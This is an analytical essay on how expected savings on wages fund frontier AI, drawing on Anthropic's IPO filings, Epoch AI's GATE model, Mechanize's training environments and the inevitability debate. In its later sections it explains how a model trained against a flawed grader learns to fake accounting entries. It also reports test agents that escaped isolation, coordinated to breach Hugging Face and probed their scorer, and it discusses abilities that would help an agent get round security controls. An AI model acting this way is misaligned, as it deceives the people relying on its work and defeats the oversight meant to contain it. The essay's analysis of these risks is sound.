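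Other estimates of the price trend change the result little. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate that prices fall 5-fold to 10-fold a year, which gives a delay of 35 to 51 days. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Emberson and Roodman also found that prices fall by 66% a quarter when a level of performance is new, but by only 32% a quarter two years later. At the slower rate, the wage cut would delay the accountant's replacement by 53 days. The delay becomes long only if prices fall much more slowly. If AI got cheaper no faster than American household electricity did between 1892 and 1973, about 5% a year, the same wage cut would delay the switch by four and a half years.

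Cheaper labour can also slow automation substantially when some of the costs of using AI don't fall with its price. The firm may have to pay for someone to check the results, for insurance against mistakes and for connecting the system to its other software. The table assumes that these costs stay constant while the price of the AI itself starts at $500 and falls by a factor of 13 every year.

| Other costs per account | Switch if the accountant costs $50 | Switch if the accountant costs $40 | Delay |
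|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | after 10.8 months | after 11.8 months | 1 month |
| $35 | after 16.4 months | after 21.5 months | 5 months |
| $42 | after 19.3 months | never | permanent |

In the last row, the firm would keep an accountant who costs $40 even if the AI were free. A tax on each use of AI would work like one of these extra costs.

Real costs probably fall more slowly than test results suggest. Emberson and Roodman acknowledge that developers may train models specifically for the tests, that a good score is not the same as useful work, and that customers don't constantly switch to the cheapest model. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* adds that the price customers pay for a product can change differently from the cost of a given capability. Falling prices may also delay some purchases. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that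 a firm has little incentive to buy now if it expects something better and cheaper within months.

Cheap labour would probably slow automation most in manual work, where an employer needs a robot or a vehicle as well as a model. It could keep people in such jobs for years, but it would do little to slow the development of AI that can do scientific research, which is what worries Karnofsky.

### From machine tools to AI models

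The example of the accountant covers only firms that are deciding whether to buy an existing system. Wages might have a larger effect on invention, because one invention can lead to others. Hémous and colleagues point out that the effect on adoption ends once every firm has adopted a machine, while inventors keep building on each other's work. In their simulation of a lasting 10% fall in high-skill pay relative to low-skill pay, automation's share of machinery patents rose by 4.3 percentage points on average between 1997 and 2011. More than half of the increase came from the effect of earlier inventions on later ones. They caution that this is not a prediction, since more automation would itself change relative pay.

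Taken at face value, an elasticity of 2 to 5 means that a 20% fall in low-skill wages would reduce automation patents by 36% to 67%. That would slow automation considerably, but the estimate is based on much smaller wage differences.

A fall in everyone's pay would have a much weaker effect than a fall in low-skill wages alone, because automation patents rise with low-skill wages but fall with high-skill wages. In the simplest version of the analysis, the elasticity of automation patents is 2.97 for low-skill wages and −2.23 for high-skill wages, so if both kinds of wages fell by a fifth, patents would fall by about 15%. In another version, which takes account of labour productivity, they would fall by only 2%.

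If AI lowered the pay of graduates alone, these estimates would imply more factory automation, because the engineers who run the robots would cost less to employ. This is the only way the patent study supports the idea that cheaper labour speeds up automation. However, the additional inventions would be machine tools and similar equipment, not dangerous advanced AI.

It is also doubtful whether the result for high-skill wages applies to AI. Industrial robots need graduates to work with them, so high graduate pay makes robots more expensive to use. But a bookkeeping or programming model would replace graduates, so high pay for accountants and programmers should encourage that kind of AI, and falling pay should discourage it. Hémous and colleagues did not test this, and they leave the question of how far rising high-skill wages explain the emergence of AI to future research.

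Even if lower wages discourage AI automation, as they do for low-skill workers and industrial machines, the effect may be weaker. Suppose a machine does $50 worth of human work at a cost of $30, leaving $20 for its maker and the customer to share. If wages fall by a fifth, the work is worth $40 and they have only $10 to share, half as much as before. If an AI model does the same work for $1, the same fall in wages reduces the gain from $49 to $39, a loss of about a fifth. The cheaper the technology is compared with the people it replaces, the less a fall in pay reduces the reward for inventing it.

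AI models are also far less specialised than the machines in the patent study. A paper-machine maker's sales depend on what paper mills pay their workers. A frontier developer can sell one model to freight companies, law firms and software companies in dozens of countries, so lower pay for accountants would reduce its potential revenue only slightly. Pay would have to fall across most kinds of office work before the developer had much less reason to build the next model.

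## How expected savings on labour pay for larger AI models

A developer that hopes to sell automated office work worldwide has to pay for the computing power first. According to the funding claim, investors provide the money because they expect a share of the wages that the developer's customers will save.

Epoch AI put this idea into equations in *GATE* (2025), named after its Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. In the model, people invest in computing power, which is used to automate tasks. Automation raises output, and people can invest part of that output in AI again.

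### From dollars to automated tasks

GATE measures the resources behind AI in effective compute, the number of calculations computers perform, adjusted for software quality. Better software gets the same result with fewer calculations. Studies cited by Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halves every 9 to 16 months.

Let H be the number of calculations a year that one dollar of hardware performs, and S the number of effective calculations that each of them is worth. The cost in dollars of one effective calculation a year is then

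1/(H × S)

Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's H100 chip, which costs about $30,000 and performs roughly 3 × 10²² calculations a year, or 10¹⁸ per dollar. Chips worth $10 billion could therefore do about 10²⁸ calculations in a year, not counting the cost of buildings, cooling, networks and staff. If hardware performance per dollar and software efficiency both doubled, the same money would buy four times as much effective compute. Software improvements also apply to chips a company already owns, whereas it has to buy new chips to benefit from better hardware.

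Research improves both. For software, GATE uses the equation

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

where I is research spending, θ and λ describe how much progress the spending buys, and φ describes how past progress affects further progress. If φ is positive, researchers use up the easy ideas first, and a constant budget produces slower and slower improvement. With φ and λ both at 0.5, for example, software that is already ten times better needs ten times the budget to keep improving at the same rate. A fixed stream of money would then not sustain steady progress, but income that grows with automation might.

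Developers divide their compute between training a model and running it. GATE allows them to make up for a smaller training run by letting the model work longer on each task:

capability = C × r^(1/m)

Here C is the compute in the largest training run, r is the compute used to run the model as a multiple of the usual amount, and m is between 1 and 2. With m at 2, a model trained with 10³⁰ calculations and run with 100 times the usual compute matches one trained with 10³¹. Developers can rarely substitute running compute for training compute beyond a factor of a few hundred or a few thousand, so the hardest tasks require a larger training run however much compute is used to run the model.

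Training a model is a fixed cost. Once a developer has trained a model, it can copy it for any number of customers and pay only to run the copies. Investors can therefore justify spending much more to train a model that can replace accountants in fifty countries than one that can replace them in a single firm.

More training lets AI do more kinds of tasks, and more compute for running it increases the number of "digital workers" on each task. Epoch AI considers two extremes for the people who used to do these tasks, in which they either all move smoothly into the remaining work or all leave the labour force for good. An imaginary planner divides the output of people and machines between consumption, AI and other capital, trying to give a typical household as much consumption as possible over time, with later consumption counting for less.

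The planner's choice is therefore a recommendation for a society that cares only about consumption, not a forecast of what investors will do. Investors receive only part of the benefit of research, and nobody knows how much compute it takes to automate a given task. GATE has optional settings for both problems, and Epoch AI expects each to lower investment. The planner's goal also leaves out the chance that the resulting AI is dangerous. *Existential risk from transformative AI* (Growiec, 2024) argues that economic incentives will probably produce AI powerful enough to transform civilisation within one to four decades, but that more compute alone cannot align it. If this is right, the loop would fund more capable AI without funding the work needed to make it safe.

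### Bottlenecks and delays

How much the planner should invest depends heavily on whether AI can eventually do everything and on how fast the economy can adjust. A much cruder calculation than GATE's gives a rough idea of the amounts involved. World output was $118 trillion in 2025, according to the World Bank figure in Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The calculation assumes a one in ten chance that investment in AI leads to an unlimited supply of cognitive labour, and that the whole world resembles the American economy Jones and Tonetti studied. By their formula, such a supply would raise output by 50% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and by 19% if it is 0.3. The table discounts these gains by 5% a year and ignores all other growth.

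| Elasticity of substitution | Delay before the gains start | Extra output a year | Most that society should pay | Most that a developer should pay if it keeps 1% of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 years | $59tn | $72tn | $720bn |
| 0.3 | 10 years | $22tn | $27tn | $270bn |
| 0.5 | 25 years | $59tn | $35tn | $350bn |
| 0.3 | 25 years | $22tn | $13tn | $130bn |

Tighter bottlenecks and a delay of fifteen more years each reduce the justified investment by more than half. If AI could do all tasks, including manual ones, human work would no longer limit output, and the planner could justify spending far more than any amount in the table.

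No society could usefully spend $72 trillion quickly. GATE includes adjustment costs, which make each additional unit of compute more expensive when everyone tries to buy at once, because chip factories and power supplies take time to build. Chips also wear out or become obsolete quickly, so those bought too early lose much of their value before the software is ready for them. Slow adjustment is therefore a reason both to spend less and to spread the spending over more years.

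The largest difference in the table is between society and the developer. Even with the more generous elasticity and the shorter delay, a developer that keeps 1% of the gains should pay no more than $720 billion in total.

Four American companies planned to spend about that much in 2026 alone.

### One per cent of the world's wages

If workers receive 50 to 60% of the $118 trillion, the world's annual wage bill is between $59 trillion and $71 trillion. *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in the Hindustan Times, reports that Anthropic has published a narrower estimate, which values knowledge workers' work at more than $40 trillion in 2025. That figure measures what they produce rather than what they are paid, so it is a high estimate of their wages.

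| | Annual amount | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for all work | $59–71tn | $590–710bn | $3.0–3.5tn |
| Value of knowledge work | $40tn | $400bn | $2tn |

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, and have since raised the total. One percent of the world's wages would not quite cover the $725 billion, while 5% would cover it more than four times over. This comparison is rough. Savings on labour would not have to pay for all of the spending, because part of it serves advertising, online shopping and ordinary data storage. But AI developers would also have to pay for staff and electricity out of their revenue.

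Developers would also have to replace much more than 1% of work to capture 1% of wages. The freight firm pays $800,000 for a system that replaces thirty-six accountants who cost $3.6 million in total, so the developer gets 22 cents for each dollar of wages replaced. At that price, developers would have to replace about 4.5% of the world's paid work to earn the equivalent of 1% of its wages, and over a fifth to earn 5%.

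If competition drove the price of AI down to two cents for each dollar of wages it replaced, AI could replace half of all human work and the companies selling it would earn only 1% of the original wage bill.

Cheaper AI gives firms a stronger motive to automate, but it leaves developers with less money for training, because most of the savings go to their customers. Anthropic warned investors that customers might spend less or move to cheaper or open-source models, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). To keep its prices up, a developer has to offer a model that can do things cheaper ones can't, which gives it a reason to train a more capable one.

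### Anthropic's accounts

The best public evidence on who pays for frontier AI comes from Anthropic, which had to disclose its finances before selling shares to the public in November 2026. It filed a prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and an update, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 2 November.

The annual figures below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), and the second- and third-quarter figures come from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). American law requires companies to have the annual accounts in a prospectus audited, but the 2026 figures are Anthropic's own and unaudited.

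| Period | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.39bn | −$2.98bn |
| 2025 | $4.59bn | −$8.06bn |
| January–March 2026 | $4.73bn | −$1.67bn |
| April–June 2026 | $11.56bn | +$0.97bn |
| July–September 2026 | $16.96bn | −$0.57bn |

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Most of this was an accounting charge, because the company's rising value increased the recorded cost of the notes it had issued to investors.

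In 2024 and 2025, revenue covered only 31% of Anthropic's operating expenses, so investors paid for most of them. In the first nine months of 2026, revenue covered 96%. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that expenses had by then grown to $34.5 billion, including $18.8 billion for compute and infrastructure. Zvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still held about $131 billion of it. Investors have therefore paid for less of Anthropic's existing models than readers might assume from headlines about its fundraising.

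For future models, Anthropic has signed purchase and lease contracts worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About half is due by the end of 2030. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) notes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments that the total excludes. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion within twelve months, more than the $67.8 billion in revenue it would make over that period at its third-quarter rate.

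Anthropic has thus made commitments in the expectation of much higher sales, and its cash reserves give it time to find out whether it was right. The share sale added to those reserves, raising $81.3 billion according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), compared with $75 billion for SpaceX's initial offering in June. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares privately, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

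These six companies make chips or rent out computers. They profit when Anthropic trains a larger model, even if its customers never dismiss any employees. Their investment could pay off through their own sales, at least for a while, so it is weaker evidence for the funding claim than the same sum from a pension fund would be. But suppliers can't keep investing this way indefinitely without money from outside the industry.

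There are no comparable accounts for OpenAI, which will probably not list its shares until 2027, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı* (2026), a Turkish article that cites CNBC. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025) reported that OpenAI expected annualised revenue of $20 billion by the end of 2025 and needed at least $100 billion in 2028, when it still planned to lose $47 billion. Such forecasts can be badly wrong. The same article reported that Anthropic forecast $15.2 billion for all of 2026, but it earned more than that in the third quarter alone.

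Anthropic and OpenAI also depend on different customers. InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* estimates that about 85% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, while most of OpenAI's comes from consumers. People who pay for a chatbot to plan holidays or help with homework are rarely saving on wages, so OpenAI could fund some of its training even if no jobs were automated.

### Replacing workers or helping them

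Anthropic has described its market to investors both as replacing labour and as helping it. In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company would estimate the size of its market from all the work that AI models could do. According to Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth $30 trillion* (2026), Anthropic and its competitors argue that their models can increasingly carry out knowledge work from start to finish, whereas older software rarely replaced people outright. In its prospectus, Anthropic more cautiously described its "near-term opportunity" as making knowledge workers more productive and so increasing the value of their work.

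Anthropic charges mainly by use and does not distinguish revenue earned by replacing workers from revenue earned by helping them, but its prices offer some clues. Its business customers pay an average of less than $75 a month for each employee who uses Claude for something other than programming, according to the prospectus, as reported in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). That is less than $900 a year, or under 1% of what an accountant costs the freight firm. To bring in $725 billion a year at this price, developers would need about 800 million such users.

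A price this low fits an assistant better than a substitute for a person, but an assistant can save labour too. If the freight firm bought access for all forty accountants, it would pay $36,000 a year. It would recover that sum if it could then leave a single vacancy unfilled, even though no AI system would have taken over anyone's whole job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the recent gap in young people's employment comes mostly from firms hiring fewer of them, so savings of this kind may be easy to miss.

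Sacra, a research firm, calculates that customers who each spent at least $100,000 over twelve months brought in 74% of Anthropic's revenue, and some 40 million smaller customers brought in the rest. The company's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic's growth is therefore better evidence about its roughly 12,000 large customers than about the average office.

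There is still little evidence of savings outside software. Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), an investment newsletter, reviewed the customer case studies in the prospectus and found those from software, cybersecurity and the life sciences impressive and the others unimpressive. Anthropic presumably chose its best examples, so it probably had no stronger ones from other industries. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% reported that AI had reduced their costs by less than 10%. That is disappointing compared with what AI developers promise, but saving even 5% on a large payroll could justify substantial spending on AI.

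Anthropic may be the best example of AI saving labour. Rai (2026) reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that, since April 2026, the company's own use of Claude, valued at customer prices, has exceeded its staff costs each month, excluding pay in shares. Yet the company had more than five times as many employees in September 2026 as at the end of 2024. Its quarterly revenue grew 86-fold over roughly the same period, which Anthropic attributes partly to employees using several AI agents for work that once required a larger team. The company could therefore use much less labour relative to its sales without having to dismiss anyone. Few firms grow this fast, however, and a freight company with stable sales could respond to the same productivity gain by dismissing staff.

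### Hopes and present earnings

At the offer price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, including shares promised to employees and others. That was 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, and the company had just made an operating loss.

Investors who pay such a price are betting on a less extreme future than the $40 trillion figure suggests. Suppose Anthropic eventually trades at 25 times its annual profit and keeps 20% of its revenue as profit. To be worth $1.5 trillion, it would then need $300 billion in annual revenue, which is 0.75% of its own estimate of the value of knowledge work. A shareholder could make money even if most office workers kept their jobs and paid for an expensive AI assistant.

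Warnings about unemployment can attract capital. ION Analytics' *Anthropic's white-collar doomsaying perfect pre-IPO theatre* argues that Amodei's forecast for entry-level office jobs was also a sales pitch to future shareholders. The following month, the stock market was in turmoil as investors worried that Claude might replace office workers at software and professional services companies. This suggests that many investors take the replacement of labour seriously, whatever Amodei's motives were.

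Present earnings matter too. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week after the company disclosed some of its finances. The shares then opened at $111.50, which took the value back to around $2 trillion. In *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, Moran (2026) quotes Gavin Ezekowitz, an investment manager who thinks the market may be moving from "investment in compute at any cost" to judging what the compute achieves. If he is right, disappointing savings on labour would reduce the money for training sooner than they would have a year earlier.

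More money does not necessarily lead to faster training. On the day Anthropic went public, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that new systems are safe, whatever the business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so other shareholders cannot outvote them on those matters. But Anthropic will struggle to pay for its compute contracts if it holds back its best products for long. Most of its large cloud agreements cannot be cancelled, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Zvi.

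### Governments as an alternative source of money

If states would pay for frontier AI anyway, expected savings on labour would make little difference to whether dangerous models get built. Governments have a military interest in AI, but an episode from 2026 suggests that the industry does not now depend on military demand. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the US Department of War had moved at least two thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models after a dispute over their military use. In the following quarter, Anthropic's revenue rose by 47%.

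The department still wanted "a diverse suite of AI capabilities" from several suppliers. It was choosing among models that private investors and customers had already paid to develop, and buying access to such a model costs far less than training one. A government in that position has little reason to reveal how much it would pay for the next training run if no private company could afford it.

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure at a rate of about $25 billion a year. A rich state could afford that if it believed its security depended on having the best model. It is much harder to imagine one paying $725 billion a year, because that spending would compete with pensions, hospitals and the rest of the armed forces. If investors gave up on AI for lack of a business case, governments could probably keep frontier development going on a smaller scale.

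In GATE's research equation, with λ at 0.5, cutting research spending by nine tenths slows software improvement by about two thirds. Hardware research would slow down too, and developers would have less money to buy chips. Expected savings on labour may therefore affect when a dangerous model arrives more than whether one does. The delay could help a great deal if people used it to make AI safer, but a military programme might be more secretive than a company that has to publish a prospectus.

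## Mechanize and the attempt to automate every job

Besides buying chips, a developer has to train its models to do jobs. A model may be trained on accounting textbooks but have no practice at chasing a supplier for a missing invoice, and few firms would let it practise on their own books. Mechanize, a San Francisco company, sells simulated workplaces where models can practise. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who had all worked at Epoch AI, founded it in April 2025. In *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (2025), they wrote that they wanted to enable "the full automation of the economy". They measured their market by the total wages of the world's workers, about $60 trillion a year.

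### Turning a job into a training task

Mechanize builds environments for reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts tasks and receives a grade for each attempt. In *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, Dina (2026) describes a programming environment as a prompt, a working codebase and a grader. The task might be to build a new feature or find a bug.

An environment for the freight firm's accountants could work like this:

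1. The builder copies the firm's accounting software, email and chat, and fills them with invented transactions. One invoice appears twice, and one supplier doesn't answer messages.
2. The prompt tells the model to close the books for March.
3. The model opens ledgers, writes emails and enters corrections until it declares the job finished.
4. A grading program checks whether the balances are right and whether the model caught the duplicate.
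5. The developer repeats this many times and adjusts the model so that successful behaviour becomes more likely.

In one common version of the last step, the developer subtracts the average grade from each attempt's grade. If a pass is worth 1 and a failure 0, and two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so the passing attempts score +0.75 and the failing ones −0.25. Training then makes every action in an attempt somewhat more likely if the attempt passed and somewhat less likely if it failed.

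If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. Environments therefore have to get harder as models improve. In May 2026 Mechanize released a test that gives an agent 24 hours to write an emulator for the Game Boy Advance handheld console from scratch, according to Zhidongxi's Chinese report *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026). Builders can also make a task harder by combining programs. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* gives the example of a coding task in which the model receives a chat message halfway through asking for a change.

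The method also rewards mistakes that the grader misses. Suppose a model can't find the reason for a $300 discrepancy and invents an entry to make the accounts balance. If the grader checks only whether they balance, training makes false entries more likely.

Good graders are much easier to write for some kinds of work than for others. Mechanize started with software because a program can test whether code runs. But its founders wrote that real jobs include long tasks without clear criteria for success, and those are the hardest to grade. An accountant deciding whether to believe a customer's excuse for late payment may not find out for months whether the decision was right.

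### Who buys the environments

Mechanize states on its website that it sells to the leading AI developers and does not train models itself. Its many competitors include Deeptune, which simulates the work of accountants, customer support staff and software operations engineers, and raised $43 million in March, according to Fortune (2026). Mercor bought Deeptune in July. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Mercor has a network of more than five million experts who write tasks and graders. The blog post announcing the purchase claimed that a model can now learn "almost any task that can be clearly defined and scored". Mercor has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells the definitions and scores.

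Google wanted Mechanize's staff more than its products. In August 2026, Business Insider reported that the two companies were discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion, three times Mechanize's valuation earlier that year and about $43 million for each of its roughly 35 employees. Google would hire some of them and receive a non-exclusive licence to the technology. Google had completed the deal by 12 September, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese article based on Business Insider's reporting. Besiroglu and more than ten engineers had moved to Google DeepMind, while Mechanize was expected to continue under a new chief executive. The final price is unclear.

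Google's motive was apparently to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in programming, where some of its recent models had done badly. So a frontier developer was willing to pay a great deal for people who know how to turn jobs into training tasks, whether or not it shared their ambition to automate every job.

### What a whole job requires

The capability claim is that a system able to do whole jobs has the abilities that make AI dangerous. Mechanize's founding statement helps test this claim because it lists the abilities the company thought a system would need to replace a worker. The table adds the ability to act without supervision, which the founders' goal of replacing people entirely implies.

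| Ability | Use at the freight firm | Possible contribution to danger |
|---|---|---|
| Using a computer | Entering payments in the ledger | The system can act without persuading a person to act for it |
| Finishing long tasks | Closing the books over several weeks | It can carry out a harmful plan that has many steps |
| Acting without supervision | Working through the night | People may notice the harm too late |
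| Recovering from obstacles | Finding another copy of a lost invoice | It can find a way around a security control |
| Coordinating with others | Settling a disputed bill with the sales team | Many copies can work towards the same harmful end |

The ability to use a computer adds little danger by itself, since even a program that copies figures from one form to another has it. The ability to recover from obstacles matters much more. An agent that can't open a file should look for another copy if the server is down, but stop if it lacks permission. The same ingenuity could help it get around either obstacle, so the agent is safe only if it can tell a fault from a prohibition and respects the prohibition.

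The overlap is greatest for loss of control. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon, by contrast, might need only good answers to technical questions from an AI, and could do the long, unsupervised work themselves. None of these abilities gives a system a harmful goal. Training against a flawed grader might give it one, though this section's only example so far is an invented ledger entry.

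METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, has the best-known measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds in 50% of attempts. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), this "time horizon" was 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR's May 2026 update put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

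METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which lowered the results for recent models by up to 20%. The tasks come mostly from software and have clear answers, so they leave out much of what makes an office job difficult.

A success rate of one half is also far too low for most employers. If a model fails at a constant rate and completes 16-hour tasks half the time, its chance of completing a task of t hours is

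0.5^(t/16)

That is 96% for an hour's work but 0.1% for a 160-hour working month. A model that noticed and fixed its own mistakes would do much better over a month. Developers who want to sell replacements for accountants therefore have a strong reason to train models to recover from obstacles, which is also the hardest ability in the table to make safe.

In July 2026, AI agents showed several of these abilities together. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills when some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, even though they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test's scorer worked.

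No one had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but they coordinated and got past barriers meant to contain them. Their interest in the scorer is also what one might fear from models trained to satisfy graders. But this was a test of hacking, so the agents were supposed to be good at it, and the incident doesn't show that training on ordinary jobs taught them to behave this way. Human error can also be enough to cause a breach. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests.

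### Replacing labour without dangerous abilities

A firm can replace many workers without giving a whole job to one autonomous agent. The freight firm could divide its accounting into pieces that would each take a person an hour, and have an accountant check every piece. On the assumptions above, about 4% of the pieces would fail, and the accountant would send them back. If a check takes six minutes, one accountant can check the work of ten. The firm would then need four accountants instead of forty, and no AI system would do more than an hour's worth of human work before someone checked it.

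This is a good objection to the idea that mass job losses require highly autonomous AI. However, supervision limits what a model is allowed to do without removing its abilities. The model that gets 96% of hour-long tasks right also finishes 16-hour tasks half the time, and it could still do so if somebody stole it or the firm stopped supervising it.

Narrow systems avoid this problem because a program that can only match invoices to payments can't plan a cyberattack, however badly the firm supervises it. But they have a commercial disadvantage, since the firm would need different programs for reminders, tax and payroll, and people would still have to do any work that none of the programs covered. A frontier developer can spread the cost of one general model over customers in every industry, so the general model may be cheaper even for a simple job.

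The original automation saved the freight firm $2.8 million a year. Removing the four accountants who stayed on as supervisors would save another $400,000, a seventh as much. In accounting, where waiting an hour for a check does little harm, a small risk of an expensive mistake could outweigh that saving. The pressure to remove people would be much greater where speed decides who wins, as it may in finance or war.

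Commercial training can also make agents more cautious. Scale, which sells training data, advertises an environment on its product page *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data* that teaches agents to notice missing or conflicting information and ask a question before acting. Employers have good reason to want this, since an agent might otherwise pay a disputed bill without asking. It is less clear whether agents would remain cautious when they could score higher by ignoring that caution, and the Hugging Face incident gives reason for doubt.

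The capability claim is therefore more convincing for the product developers want to sell, a general agent that could do any job unsupervised, than for what employers need. Such an agent would have most of the practical abilities required to escape human control, but employers could replace a large fraction of their workers with much less independent systems.

### The case for inevitability

In *The future of AI is already written*, Mechanize's founders Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that somebody is bound to build agents that can replace people entirely, because such agents will be much more useful than tools. In their view, people can only choose whether to speed this up or wait for others to do it.

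Part of their evidence is that inventors often have the same idea at the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process that still produces the world's aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

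These cases show that one inventor who abstains changes little. If Hall had given up, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. If Mechanize gave up, that would probably change little too, since SemiAnalysis names eight other companies that build similar environments. But Hall's and Héroult's governments were not trying to stop them. Simultaneous invention is a reason to doubt that a single company can prevent a technology by refusing to build it, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a law binding every company could.

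The founders also point to societies that developed separately. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, they had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and a professional army, much like Spain. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, and compare this to the eyes of humans and octopuses, which evolved separately but are similar in structure.

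Luke Drago, a co-author of *The Intelligence Curse*, answered them in *Technocalvinism*, a guest post for the Cosmos Institute, which supports people building AI for human flourishing. He points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. They had no suitable draught animals, which is the usual explanation, but they could have used handcarts. The Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. Roman builders had a durable concrete that nobody could reproduce for almost two thousand years.

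If a determinist replies that wheels reached Mexico eventually, Drago thinks the theory can never be proved wrong, because it has no time limit. Such a theory would also matter little in practice here, because most people who want to stop dangerous AI would welcome a delay of several centuries.

Both sides have a commercial interest in the debate. The founders' essay ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs at Mechanize, while Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that work on behalf of individual users. Drago argues that people who really believed full automation was inevitable would not need to recruit. This is not quite fair, since the founders say that engineers can make it happen sooner. Drago's stronger argument is that AI depends on a small number of talented people, who could choose to build something else. Google's willingness to discuss a $1.5 billion deal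 for a company of 35 people supports this.

The founders' most important argument is about deliberately restraining technology. They accept that governments have held back nuclear power, but think this was easy because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams do the same job at a similar price. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and many countries built them. Britain tried to stop the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States failed to contain strong encryption in the 1990s. Barnett and colleagues argue that the taboo on human cloning has held because any competitive advantage from cloning would take decades to appear, which gives people little reason to break it.

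Drago objects that this reasoning can't be proved wrong, since anyone can say afterwards that a technology people gave up must not have been very useful. But one can judge usefulness in advance by estimating the price and quality of the alternatives, and then use the criterion to make a prediction.

The criterion's record is mixed. Eight decades after the first nuclear weapon was built, only nine states have them, although nothing else does what they do. Treaties, pressure from allies and control of materials seem to have limited the spread of a technology that is uncontrollable by that criterion. This offers little reassurance about AI if a single uncontrolled system could cause a catastrophe.

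Renewable energy raises a different problem for the founders' argument. Drago notes that wind and solar power were once poor substitutes for fossil fuels, but governments and investors funded them until they became competitive. People can therefore sometimes create the substitute that makes restraint possible, and Drago wants them to do the same with AI that assists workers.

The founders would not want to delay full automation even if they could. They expect it to bring medical cures, longer lives and great wealth. Mechanize argues in a separate essay, *Life after work*, that people would live well without jobs. However, Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett, one of the founders, gave a one in three chance that human wages would fall below subsistence within twenty years, and a two in three chance within a hundred.

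### Assistants as substitutes for agents

By the founders' criterion, a society can hold back autonomous agents if AI tools that assist workers do the job about as well for nearly the same price. The freight firm's figures allow a rough estimate of how good those tools would have to be. Its AI system costs $800,000 a year, and the four accountants who check it bring the total to $1.2 million. Suppose the firm instead had accountants do all the work and paid $900 a year for each one's AI assistant, which is close to the upper limit for Anthropic's average business price.

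| How much more an accountant does with the assistant | Accountants needed | Annual cost | Compared with the agent system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as much | 32 | $3.2m | 2.7 times the cost |
| Twice as much | 20 | $2.0m | 1.7 times the cost |
| 3.3 times as much | 12 | $1.2m | About the same |
| Ten times as much | 4 | $0.4m | A third of the cost |

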